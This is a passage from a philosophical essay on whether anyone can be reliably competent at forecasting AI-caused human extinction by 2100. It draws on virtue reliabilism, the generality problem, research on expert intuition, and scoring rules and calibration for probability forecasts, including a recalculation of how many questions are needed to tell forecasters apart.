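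### A borrowed view of AI risk

Suppose an official needs a view on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050. She asks the first AI researcher she meets at a conference, who says no, and she believes him. He is an excellent judge, and he is right.

Her position resembles that of Morris, but her way of choosing whom to trust is less reliable. Most adults who live in a city give roughly correct directions to its landmarks, and a visitor who has been misled usually finds out within a few blocks. AI researchers disagree about catastrophe. If 60% of those at the conference would have said no and the rest yes, someone who trusts the first researcher they meet will be right either 60% or 40% of the time, depending on which answer is true. The excellence of the researcher she did meet does not change this rate. She is closer to the driver among the façades, because she has found a real expert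 in surroundings where her way of looking for one is unreliable.

The official could earn more credit by choosing her source carefully. Lackey accepts that someone who checks the reputations and specialties of several historians before consulting one of them deserves some credit for what she learns. The official could similarly ask which researchers have studied the question longest and whose arguments survive criticism. This would help her only if researchers with those qualities are more likely to be right about catastrophes. She cannot learn whether they are by comparing their past answers with what happened, though she could make a similar comparison for historians whose claims others have checked in the archives.

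Earning little credit is not shameful. Greco thinks success from ability is valuable in itself. Piller, in *Knowledge as Achievement*, disagrees, because some achievements are wicked and some knowledge is pointless. But he does think that people with a legitimate interest in a question want to depend on luck as little as possible in answering it. If a borrowed view is true, it can guide the official's decisions as well as one she worked out herself. But anyone who asks for her opinion should also ask how she chose the researcher.

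### Filling in the blanks

The statement that the hypothetical forecaster "has the ability to forecast AI" leaves R, C and E unspecified. They are fairly easy to specify for her benchmark questions. R is a correct yes-or-no answer. C might require that she is rested and has read the published scores. E could be a period in which laboratories publish their results and scores improve at about the recent pace. If she has answered 50 such questions and got 45 right, her assessors can estimate her rate of success at 90%.

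Even this result needs careful interpretation, because if the answer to 45 of those questions was yes, someone who always said yes would have done equally well. The problem is much worse with extinction. If humanity survives until 2100 in almost all the close worlds, a person who says without thinking that it won't go extinct by then has an almost perfect success rate, while someone who studies the matter for years and sometimes concludes that it will does worse. Greco can exclude the thoughtless answer because no integrated intellectual ability produced it. But if the forecaster's careful reasoning also leads her to say no in all these worlds, her success rate does not show that she can tell a world heading for extinction from a safe one.

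R could naturally include this discrimination, as Greco sometimes requires with barns. She would then have to answer yes in worlds where extinction is coming and no in worlds where it isn't. Greco's definition leaves out the worlds where extinction is coming unless they are close. If they are close, her answers in them matter a great deal, but her assessors have never seen her give one in such a world.

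The description of C must not assume success. A defender might say that she is reliable about extinction when she reasons from a sound theory of how AI will affect society. But if a theory is sound only when it leads to correct answers, everyone is reliable under this condition, just as everyone succeeds in raising an arm if they raise it. The defender has to describe the theory in some other way, for example by its assumptions and the evidence for them, and then give a reason to think that people who use it are usually right. E is even harder to specify, because the surroundings in which AI develops may change greatly before 2100 and the definition does not determine which of them to include.

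Suppose her forecast about 2035 comes true, and AI has automated most of today's research work. On the salience account, her credit would depend partly on who is asking. A journalist might give her a lot if nearly everyone else had predicted otherwise. A ministry seeking a forecaster for the following decade would care less about how unusual her answer was and more about whether her method would work again. Greco's later account fits the ministry's interest better. On that account, she gets credit if her ability contributed to her being right in a way that would regularly serve people who need to know where AI is heading. A single success cannot establish that, even if her reasons match what happened. The ministry would also need to know whether she would still have been right if events had gone somewhat differently.

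A forecast about extinction may affect the outcome. Suppose a rival predicts extinction, governments take strict precautions because they believe him, and humanity survives. His answer was false, but this need not show that he lacked ability. Vetter and Jaster note that people do not lose the ability to do a handstand whenever they are on a shaky boat, and the precautions might similarly have spoiled a skilled performance. The forecaster correctly answered no. But if she had not expected any precautions and humanity would have perished without them, the precautions would explain why she was right much better than her ability would, and she would deserve little credit.

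## Whether a competence can exist in an unfamiliar domain without feedback

Greco ties every ability to an environment, and nobody has settled which environment to use for a forecast about 2100. Even if that were settled, the hypothetical forecaster's claim that AI will not cause human extinction by 2100 answers a question that belongs to several kinds, and she might be reliable about one kind but not another. Until we know which kind counts, it is unclear what having the competence would mean, even setting aside whether anyone could detect it.

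### One judgment and its many types

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, illustrate the generality problem with a woman named Smith, who looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple nearby. Like the reading of the stopped clock, the process behind her belief belongs to many types, which differ in reliability. Forming a belief by sight is fairly reliable, and identifying a maple by its leaves is more reliable. Identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction is usually unreliable, but Smith's process belongs to this type too, because a window pane is a solid obstruction.

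Reliabilists therefore need a general rule for picking the type that matters. Conee and Feldman compare a theory without such a rule to the claim that horses win races by being "the suitable type" of horse. That claim explains nothing if we decide which type is suitable after seeing which horse won. Similarly, once we have decided that Smith knows about the maple, we can easily find a description of her process that makes it count as reliable.

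Sosa and Greco assess a person's dispositions instead of her processes, but they still have to decide how broadly to describe a disposition. Suppose someone judges an object using only her ability to tell black from white. Conee and Feldman ask whether the relevant mechanism is her whole visual apparatus or just the part sensitive to black and white. The same question arises about a forecaster's competence, which could be a broad skill at forecasting or a narrow skill at extending curves on a graph.

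Alston proposed using whichever psychological function is at work when the belief forms. This should appeal to a virtue reliabilist, because it picks out something real in the person. But Conee and Feldman reply that several such functions are at work together. Smith's tendency to identify maples by this leaf shape is part of a broader tendency to sort trees by their shapes, and her belief manifests both. They compare this to a pot of water boiling at sea level, which is equally a case of water boiling at sea level, of water boiling and of a liquid boiling.

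Choosing the narrowest description doesn't help either. In another of their examples, Jones counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six and gets nine, which he believes is the magic number for elms. Only elm leaves happen to have that many notches, so anyone who sees such a leaf and concludes that it came from an elm will always be right, however silly the reasoning. The narrowest description of the extinction forecast has the same defect, because under it a thoughtless "no" does exactly as well as a careful one.

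### Three descriptions of the extinction forecast

Suppose the forecaster reasons that AI systems will keep improving at roughly the recent pace, that governments and companies will have time to respond, and that some systems will become more capable than people but will not wipe people out. Her conclusion is a single judgment with at least three fair descriptions.

The forecaster's prediction can be described as a forecast of technical trends. People have had decades of practice with these, and some trends have been remarkably steady. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, call Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, highly successful even though it extrapolates the trend without identifying its causes. The forecaster's 45 correct answers to 50 benchmark questions also concern technical trends. Under this description,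 she is plausibly competent.

The extinction forecast also concerns a large social change, comparable to industrialization. Such changes have been rare, and people who lived through their beginnings often misjudged where they would lead. The nearest evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts. Kahneman and Klein report that highly educated and experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts of political events. If the extinction forecast is similar to those, a good record on benchmarks would do little to make up for the difficulty of the task.

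Finally, the forecast is a judgment about how agents more capable than humans will behave. Nobody has experience of such agents, and familiar contests between unequal players are only a limited guide. A club chess player can be nearly certain that she will lose to a grandmaster, even though she can't predict his moves. Kahneman and Klein mention that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find by themselves. So a weaker player may be able to judge who will win without being able to judge how. But the rules of chess guarantee that the players want opposite results. The forecaster also has to judge whether advanced AI systems would want something incompatible with human survival, so the chess example alone does not justify similar confidence about the outcome.

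All three descriptions are true of her judgment at once, just as Smith was both looking at a leaf and looking through a window. But the case for calling her competent is good under the first description, weak under the second and almost absent under the third, even though she and her forecast are the same in each.

### Interests and settled practice

One proposal is to let people's interests decide which type is relevant. Greco does this with the barns, and Mark Heller argues more generally that the relevant type depends on the context in which someone uses the word "reliable". Conee and Feldman agree that this sometimes works. In their example, a man has three ways to start his old car: rolling it downhill and shifting into gear, jump-starting it, or praying and turning the key. If he jump-starts it and remarks that the process is reliable, everyone knows which process he means. But people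 rarely have such a list in mind when they say somebody knows something.

An interested observer can also be wrong about what the person did. Suppose Smith identifies a bird by its song. Jones sees that she had only a brief glimpse of it in poor light and concludes that she was guessing. Whether Smith knows depends on the reliability of recognizing birds by song, whatever Jones has in mind. So an observer's interests can at most help choose among the types that a judgment really belongs to.

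In 1991 Sosa suggested that the relevant types are those about which the believer's community can usefully generalize. Conee and Feldman object that a community may be able to generalize usefully about several types. The suggestion works better where a community already shares a practice, as Sosa's later discussion of hunting with bow and arrow shows. He told Marshall that such a hunt, unlike tennis, has no formal definition of success, but that knowledgeable observers would still tend to agree about when a shot is too risky. They know what the hunt is for, what a quiver holds and how likely a better target is to come along.

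No settled practice of this kind seems to exist for judging whether AI will cause human extinction. People disagree about whose experience is relevant. A forecaster may class the question with other forecasts, an AI researcher with questions about AI, and a historian with past upheavals. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Forecasting (with) AI* cites the researcher Andrew Critch's warning against assuming that an expert in nuclear engineering or AI is also an expert in reasoning about human extinction. Agreement among knowledgeable observers cannot determine the domain if people disagree about who those observers are.

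Interests may narrow the choice of description, but not in a way that helps the forecaster. An official deciding whether to impose precautions has little reason to care how often the forecaster is right about chips, and needs to know whether she would be right in situations where extinction is a real possibility. In most of those situations, the behavior of very capable systems would be crucial. The official therefore has reason to choose the description under which the forecaster has the least experience. A community could also agree on a definition of competence about extinction, but that would not make anybody better at forecasting it.

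### No fact, or a fact that nobody knows

Someone who says "we can't say whether she is reliable about extinction" could mean that she would be right at some definite rate that nobody can find out, or that there is no such rate because the question is incomplete.

The best argument that there is no fact starts from the point that a success rate is a share of some class of cases. Asking for her rate without choosing a class is like asking whether an animal is small without saying whether we are comparing it with mice or elephants. If her psychology, her audience's interests and her community's practice don't determine the class, it is hard to see what else could. Alston's definition of reliability has a related problem. He counts a process as reliable if it would yield a high proportion of truths in a wide range of situations of the sort "we typically encounter". Conee and Feldman ask whether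 perception during space travel would be atypical however common it became. A world with transformative AI raises the same doubt, since it is not typical now but might be typical for most of the century.

A reliabilist can accept this conclusion more easily in the forecaster's case than in ordinary cases. Smith plainly knows that there is a maple nearby, so a theory that doesn't settle whether her belief is justified is defective. Conee and Feldman rely on such clear cases, and they allow that there may not always be a fact about whether a belief is justified. Few people have an equally firm view about whether the forecaster's answer is justified. If reliabilism doesn't settle that question, this might be the right result.

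The best opposing argument is that a success rate can exist without anyone having measured it. Once we choose a class of questions and circumstances, how often the forecaster would be right depends on her dispositions and on how AI and human societies work. The kidnapped man in the mine had a definite rate of success at finding gold before anyone opened his sack. We may not even need to choose a single class. Suppose we call someone reliable if she is right at least 75% of the time, and the forecaster would be right 90% of the time about technical trends, 85% about large social changes and 80% about very capable agents. She would be reliable under every description, so we would not need to settle which one matters.

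If the figures were instead 90%, 60% and 50%, the answer would depend on the description. Without a reason to prefer one description, there would be no unqualified fact about whether she is reliable about extinction. Both arguments are therefore partly right. Each description may well have a rate that nobody knows. Whether the unqualified question also has an answer depends on how much these rates differ, and nobody knows that either.

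An official who thinks the forecaster's rate is definite but unknown can consider how likely each possible rate is and decide how much weight to give her on average. But if the question of her rate is incomplete because it doesn't specify the kind of case, averaging the 90% for trends with the 50% for capable agents would not estimate anything. The official should instead say which cases matter to the decision.

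Neither view implies that forecasting extinction is impossible. If it is impossible, then there is a fact about her reliability, namely that it is poor. Kahneman and Klein draw a similar conclusion about long-term political forecasting from Tetlock's study. They think it must fail because large-scale historical developments are too complex. Their example is that the 20th century would surely have been very different if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how.

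The example is persuasive about the course of particular wars and revolutions but less so about broad outcomes, since electric lighting would probably have spread across the world in any case. Extinction is a broad outcome, and it might be like electric lighting if most ways of developing AI led to the same result. But it might depend on a few decisions by a few people, in which case even an excellent judge could do little better than a poor one.

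### Dispositions that nobody has tested

If there is a fact about the forecaster's reliability, she could in principle be reliable on questions about extinction without ever having received outcome feedback on one, just as a glass that nobody ever strikes is still fragile.

However, the glass is fragile because of how it was made, with the same materials and methods as other glasses that broke. It would be remarkable if a person's way of thinking led reliably to the truth about some subject when nothing had shaped it to do so. Natural selection shaped eyesight, since animals that misjudged where things were tended to leave fewer descendants. Sosa similarly told Marshall that evolution has predisposed our brains to acquire much of our common sense. Nothing like this has prepared anyone to think reliably about transformative AI.

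The glass example shows only that a competence can exist without being tested. A competence still needs a cause, and outcome feedback is the usual cause of skill. Anyone who claims that the forecaster is competent without such feedback should be able to say what else produced the competence.

### How experts usually acquire their skill

Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it. Researchers questioned them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

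Kahneman and Klein accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This explains why they think skilled intuition requires a predictable environment and a chance to learn its regularities. Chess masters are thought to need about 10,000 hours to learn 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, although a child learns to tell dogs from cats much faster. The environment can involve chance. Poker, for example, is regular enough for skill to develop, because good bets improve a player's prospects even though she will lose some of them.

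Kahneman and Klein think that without the opportunity to learn, an intuition could be accurate only by luck. If the forecaster's answer to the extinction question is a gut feeling, this is a strong reason to doubt that it manifests a competence. Neither she nor anyone she has learned from has ever seen such an event, so she cannot recognize the signs that one is coming.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Forecasters of extinction get no feedback from outcomes, but they quickly learn which forecasts impress their colleagues and attract readers. Years of this could make a forecaster more persuasive and confident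 without making her more accurate.

The psychologist James Shanteau looked for the features of tasks that help experts do well. In *Competence in experts* (1992), he argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different domains. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at fields like clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking had concentrated on fields like physics. He found good performance among astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges, chess masters and insurance analysts, for instance, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The tasks differed in the following features.

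| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| The object of judgment stays the same | The object of judgment changes |
| Decisions concern things | Decisions concern behavior |
| Experts agree about what they are judging | Experts disagree about what they are judging |
| Problems are more predictable | Problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
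| Tasks recur | Tasks are unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is available | Only subjective analysis is available |
| The problem divides into parts | The problem does not divide into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

The forecaster's benchmark questions fall on both sides of this table, because they recur and provide feedback but concern AI systems, which change quickly. The extinction question falls almost entirely on the right. It is unique, provides no feedback that anyone could learn from in time, and concerns the behavior of people, institutions and possibly machines. But a few of these features may be results of expertise as well as causes of it. For example, steelmakers had little objective analysis to rely on until chemists could measure the carbon in their steel. A field might therefore fall on the right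 because it is young.

Armstrong and Sotala argued on similar grounds that predicting when human-level AI will arrive is a task unsuited to good expert performance. They also mistakenly reported that, in a set of 95 such predictions, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Their argument from the features of the task does not depend on the comparison, but it has less evidence behind it than many readers of the original paper would have thought.

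Unfavorable conditions don't rule out good answers either. MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, cites the same argument but adds that the experts in one survey published in 1973 did pretty well. Asked how long it would take computers to reach the intelligence of an adult human, they most often answered more than 50 years. We can't tell from one cautious answer to one question whether they were right through skill or luck.

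Shanteau placed nurses, physicians and auditors on both his list of professions in which experts perform well and his list of those in which they perform poorly. Kahneman and Klein call this mix of skill and lack of skill fractionated expertise, and regard it as the normal condition of professionals. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will succeed commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced, although the two questions draw on much of the same information. This counts against describing competences broadly. Skill at judging a firm's prospects can fail to extend to judging its share price, so we should not assume that skill at forecasting AI benchmark results extends to forecasting whether humanity will survive.

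### Competence inherited from the parts

A defender of the forecaster can reply that all this concerns intuition and experience, whereas the forecaster reached her answer by explicit reasoning. Larrick and Feiler distinguish between expertise, which comes from experience and training, and intelligence, which they describe as pure reasoning ability. Perhaps she can reason from subjects in which people receive feedback to one in which they don't.

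In some cases, a person can be competent in an unfamiliar domain without feedback from it. Someone who is good at arithmetic can multiply two ten-digit numbers that nobody has multiplied before. She has had no feedback on that product, but she has had plenty on the steps, and the rules of multiplication guarantee that correct steps lead to a correct answer. An engineer can likewise calculate the load on a bridge of a new design from the tested strength of its materials, and astronomers can calculate the path of a newly discovered asteroid. Their competence in the new case comes from their competences in its parts.

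Goldman's theory helps explain when this works by distinguishing processes that start from beliefs the person already has, such as inference, from those that don't. As Conee and Feldman explain, Goldman counts a process of the first kind as reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs when its starting beliefs are true, and its conclusion is justified only if those starting beliefs are justified too. The forecaster therefore needs good premises as well as a good way of combining them. Conee and Feldman doubt that the distinction solves the generality problem, partly because someone still has to say which type of inference she used.

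Her premises might come from subjects in which she or others have a real competence. She can learn from engineering how fast chips can improve, and the history of regulation can help her judge how governments respond to new dangers. She can also check her arithmetic. But if an argument needs five independent steps and she gets each right 90% of the time, she will get all five right only about 59% of the time. Even at 95% per step, she will get all five right only about 77% of the time. She might still reach the right answer through errors that cancel out, but, as with Isabella and the altered proof, that success would not be to her credit.

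Some arguments are more forgiving because only one of several things has to go right. Suppose she thinks humanity will survive if any one of three safeguards works, and that each has a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is only 0.8%. But a sufficiently capable system might defeat all three in the same way, and then the chance could be close to 20%. She may have excellent grounds for each 20% estimate and still be wrong by a factor of 25 about the chance that all three fail. Competence about each safeguard separately is not enough to judge how they would behave together against such a system, which is a question about the new domain.

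Parts of the forecaster's competence may also fail in the new domain. Kahneman and Klein note that a few of the cues the neonatal nurses used were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A skilled nurse who had worked only with adults would have misread those cues. The forecaster learned about institutions from crises that unfolded at human speed and in which people made the decisions. Her knowledge may apply equally well to crises that AI systems drive, or it may lead her to expect institutions to respond in time when they would not.

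Combining information is a separate skill, and people are often bad at it. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated how she weighed the test's 11 scales. When he applied the formulas to new cases, they were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, probably because people, unlike formulas, weigh the same information differently on different occasions.

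This result is encouraging for someone without outcome feedback, because Goldberg could build the formulas from the clinicians' judgments alone. He needed the patients' true diagnoses only to show that the formulas were better. The forecaster could similarly write down her premises and a rule that weights them as she does, then apply the rule consistently. This would make her more accurate if her weights are already roughly right. If they are wrong, the rule will repeat the error in every forecast.

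The forecaster also needs a complete list of premises. Kahneman and Klein say that anyone who wants to replace human judgment with a formula needs confidence that it includes the right variables, a body of similar cases, and some assurance that changing conditions will not make the formula obsolete. Someone multiplying numbers does not have this problem, because the rules of arithmetic determine when she has finished. An engineer can use tested bridges and a theory of loads to check what she might have left out. An argument about extinction can fail because of something nobody thought to include, even if every part the forecaster considered is sound.

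Suppose the forecaster and a rival agree about computing trends, how governments behave and every calculation, but disagree about whether humanity will survive. They have the same competences in these areas, so those competences cannot explain why one of them is right. Their disagreement must come from how they combine these judgments or from what they believe about agents more capable than humans, and neither of them has had any practice with either.

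## What a track record of probability judgments can show

The hypothetical forecaster's considered answer to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is a probability of 3%. Neither survival nor extinction would make that estimate true or false, whereas a "no" would be either right or wrong. This is awkward for virtue reliabilists because it isn't obvious what would make the estimate successful.

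Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, raises the same difficulty for reliabilists in general, since no process can produce a high proportion of true credences if credences cannot be true. He considers a simple fix, which is to count a credence as a success when the proposition it is about is true. Suppose it rains on 90% of days in some city, and a forecaster who knows this gives every day next month a 51% chance of rain. If it happens to rain every day, all her forecasts succeed by this standard, although 51% was obviously too low. The fix works even less well for the extinction forecast, because the 3% credence would count as a success only if extinction occurred.

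Reliabilists have better proposals for what success means for a credence. It might mean coming close to the outcome, belonging to a set of credences that matches observed frequencies, or matching what the evidence supports.

### Closeness to the outcome

Forecasters usually measure closeness with a scoring rule. If someone gives an event the probability x, her Brier score is (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't. Her logarithmic (log) score is −ln x if the event happens and −ln(1 − x) if it doesn't. As defined here, lower scores are better. If humanity survives until 2100, the forecaster's 3% will earn a Brier score of 0.0009 and a log score of about 0.03. If AI causes extinction, the scores will be about 0.94 and 3.5. The rules differ most in how they penalize mistaken certainty. Someone who gave extinction a probability of zero and was wrong would get a Brier score of 1 but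 an infinite log score.

Using the plain distance between credence and outcome as the penalty would reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely. Under plain distance, she expects to lose 0.42 if she says 70% but only 0.30 if she says 100%. Under the Brier score, she expects to lose 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%, so she does better to report what she thinks. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper, which means that a person always expects to do best by stating her actual credence.

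Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, uses such rules to extend reliabilism to the credences people have before they have any evidence. On this view, a credence is reliable to the extent that it is accurate on average across relevantly similar situations. Beddor measures accuracy as one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. If the relevant situations are one rainy world and one sunny world, a 90% credence in rain scores 0.99 in the first and 0.19 in the second, for an average of 0.59. A 20% credence averages 0.66. The best credence equals the share of situations in which it rains, which here is 50% and averages 0.75.

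By the same reasoning, 3% would be the most reliable starting credence in extinction if AI causes extinction in 3% of the relevantly similar situations. Beddor leaves open whether these are the nearby possibilities or those in which conditions are normal for the person's faculties. The choice hardly matters for the claim that the moon is made of cheese, which is false in both sets of situations, but it could matter a great deal for extinction, where it is as unsettled as the choice of a domain.

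Beddor conjectures that probability judgments are accurate enough if their average accuracy is the best a person can achieve on the topic. Tang had earlier resisted a similar idea, using the example of someone who knows that q is false and that q would be true if p were, but can't draw the conclusion that p is false and so has little confidence in it. Her credence doesn't become perfectly justified just because she can't do better. The objection has some force here, since everyone's best may be poor when the topic is extinction. Even if the forecaster's 3% met Beddor's standard, an official couldn't infer that the true risk was anywhere near 3%.

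Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, has a more general objection to measuring reliability by closeness to the outcome. Suppose a birdwatcher gives a 70% chance that a cardinal is in a tree whenever she sees a certain red patch, and 70% of such patches are in fact cardinals. When she sees a blue patch, she gives a 60% chance to a blue jay, although 95% of blue patches are blue jays. Her average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 for cardinals and 0.17 for blue jays. She scores better on the birds she misjudges, only because blue patches are more informative than red ones. Dunn concludes that the score measures something other than reliability.

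This seems right about the birdwatcher, and it is a useful warning about comparing forecasters who answered different questions. A low penalty can come from skill or from easy questions, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

### Calibration and the constant forecast

Dunn proposes that reliability for credences is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 70% on many occasions, the event happens on 70% of them. This standard correctly counts the birdwatcher as perfectly reliable about cardinals and unreliable about blue jays.

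Calibration is one of two parts into which the Brier score divides. Sort a person's N forecasts into groups according to the probability she stated. If group j contains nⱼ forecasts, bⱼ is the probability she stated for them and rⱼ is the share of the events that happened, her average Brier score is

Σ (nⱼ/N)(rⱼ − bⱼ)² + Σ (nⱼ/N) rⱼ(1 − rⱼ).

The first sum is the calibration score, which is zero when every stated probability equals the observed frequency. The second is the refinement score, which is low when each of her groups consists almost entirely of events that happened or almost entirely of events that didn't, so it measures how well she distinguishes the two.

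The difference is clearest with a forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Suppose it rains on 20 of 100 days. Ana says 20% every day without looking at the sky. Bea picks out 20 days and says 80% on each, and it rains on 16 of them. She says 5% on the other 80 days, and it rains on 4 of them. Cleo picks out the same 20 days as Bea but gives less extreme probabilities, 60% on those days and 25% on the rest.

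| Forecaster | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (always 20%) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Bea (80% or 5%) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Cleo (60% or 25%) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

Ana and Bea are both perfectly calibrated, but Ana can't tell a wet day from a dry one. Cleo can, and her forecasts are more useful than Ana's even when taken at face value. Anyone who knew about Cleo's timidity could correct for it and do as well as Bea. Nobody could improve Ana's forecasts this way, because they don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

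Tang uses a forecaster like Ana to argue that calibration isn't enough for justification. If she ignores strong new evidence of rain, her 20% is no longer justified, however well it matches the long-run frequency. A person can even be calibrated without knowing any frequencies, by giving 50% to every statement she considers and to its negation, since exactly half of them will be true.

Dunn accepts that such a person is reliable and denies that this is a problem, since reliability is only one virtue among several. He compares two methods of judging whether a swollen finger is broken. One assigns 70% to every swollen finger. The other is also based on pain, and assigns 90% to very painful fingers and 50% to the rest. If these figures match the frequencies, both methods are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better refinement score (0.17 instead of 0.21), and a doctor would prefer it.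 Dunn suggests that refinement captures this further virtue. He seems entitled to use "reliability" this way, but then an official choosing between forecasters should want more than reliability.

Like Greco's abilities, reliability in Dunn's sense depends on what would happen in nearby circumstances as well as on past results. A track record is only evidence of reliability and can mislead, especially if it is short.

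A constant forecast scores particularly well when events are rare. If 5 events in 1,000 happen, someone who says 0.5% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of about 0.005, far better than Bea's 0.07, but has shown no ability to tell which events will happen. Someone who says 0% every time also scores about 0.005, only 0.000025 worse.

### What the evidence supports

Tang thinks closeness to the outcome and calibration are both flawed measures because they leave out evidence. If someone can see only the silhouette of what may be a horse, a middling credence that it is a horse can be perfectly justified. Yet no process that produces middling credences can have a perfect Brier score.

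A credence can be the right response to the evidence without matching the event's objective probability, so it doesn't help to require a match. Tang imagines a man, Jack, who knowingly tells the truth 60% of the time and lies the rest of the time. Each of his claims has an objective probability of either 0 or 1. A listener who knows only Jack's habits should give each claim a credence of 60%, although this matches none of the probabilities. Similarly, 3% may be the right response to the evidence anyone has now about whether AI will cause extinction, even if events already under way have settled the question.

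On Tang's account, a credence is justified if it approximately equals the probability of the claim given the evidence the person bases it on, and if taking into account any other evidence she has wouldn't change that probability. He understands this probability as the frequency with which similar claims are true when people have similar evidence. Zhao (2022), in *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence*, objects that Tang doesn't properly explain how justification comes in degrees, but thinks the account can be repaired.

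Pettigrew (2018), in *What is justified credence?*, argues that these proposals are closer than they look. If we describe a process narrowly, as the one that gives a certain credence to a certain claim on certain evidence, it is calibrated just when the credence matches how often the claim is true in nearby cases where the person has that evidence. This is essentially Tang's condition. Pettigrew thinks that neither Dunn nor Tang explains why anyone should want to meet it, since a credence could match many other quantities, such as the proportion of other people who hold it. He answers that, if accuracy is measured by a continuous and strictly proper rule, the credence with the best expected accuracy given the evidence is the one that matches how often the claim is true in those nearby cases.

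So the three kinds of success largely require the same credence, but they differ in what a person has achieved once the outcome is known. Suppose the evidence about a benchmark supports a 60% chance that an AI system will pass it next year, and a rash forecaster says 95%. If one does, she gets a better score than someone who said 60%. *On Justified Credence* calls such accuracy unmerited, and asks whether the score of the credence she should have had sets an upper limit on "meritorious accuracy". Konek's *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability* similarly holds that credences can amount to knowledge only if their accuracy is the product of cognitive ability. Both ideas are close to Sosa's view of the archer whose arrow reaches the target with the help of two gusts.

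The forecaster could also express her view as an ordinary belief that the available evidence makes extinction 3% likely. This belief is true or false, so it can be apt in Sosa's sense, meaning true because of her competence at weighing such evidence. It could be apt today, whereas the accuracy of her 3% forecast depends on what happens by 2100.

This seems the best account of what she is trying to do, but it makes her success harder to detect. Even if humanity survives, the evidence could have supported 3%, 0.1% or 30%. On Tang's understanding of probability, the correct figure also depends on which claims are "like" the claim that AI will cause extinction, and people disagree about that. Her assessors therefore have to rely on scores, which measure something they can observe, and hope that enough of them will show whether her credences generally match the evidence.

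### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that we could not realistically collect enough scores. They think that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by citing data on similar events or by deriving it from a trusted theory, and that neither is available for extinction from AI. The forecaster can then only appeal to her skill, on the grounds that she has been right before, even though she can't show how she reached her number.

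They reply partly that a track record supports only judgments about similar questions. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, her record would give us no reason to expect them. They also argue that a record would not help even without this problem, because extinction is a rare event and scores are bad at detecting errors about rare events.

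They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. In both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows the true probability of every event and states it. G knows it too, but says 1% whenever it is lower than that, even if it is one in a million. F is the better forecaster. They ask how many forecasts each would have to make for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

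G's minimum, ε, is 0.01 here. F and G differ only on events whose true probability is below ε, which make up a fraction ε of all events. On those events, F's expected advantage is on the order of ε for the log score and ε² for the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it is on the order of ε² and ε³, respectively. Luck makes both forecasters' scores vary widely from one event to the next, and the number of forecasts needed to detect a small difference despite this variation grows with the inverse square of the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this number is on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, for the log score and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score.

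These are rough orders of magnitude, and working out the constants raises them. F's average advantage in log score is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, while the standard deviation of a single score is about 0.5. Detecting that advantage requires around 2 billion forecasts from each forecaster, or around 2 trillion with the Brier score, and nobody will ever have a track record that long.

### When both forecasters answer the same questions

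Most of this difficulty comes from stipulating that F and G forecast different events. If F's events happen to turn out more predictably than G's, F will score better for that reason alone, and this effect of luck is much larger than the effect of the small difference in skill. Forecasting competitions can avoid this by asking everyone the same questions. F and G then give identical answers about every event with a true probability of at least 1%, so their scores on those events are identical and add no noise to the comparison.

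What matters now is how much the difference between their scores varies. For the log score, this difference still averages about ε²/4 per event, but its standard deviation is only about ε/2, or 0.005. The number of shared questions needed is then about

N ≈ z² × (ε/2)² ÷ (ε²/4)² = 4z²/ε²,

where z is 1.645 for a 95% chance that F comes out ahead. With ε at 0.01, this is about 108,000 questions. For the Brier score the corresponding formula is 3z²/ε², which gives about 81,000. The log-score figure is about a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate, and the Brier figure is less than a ten-millionth of theirs.

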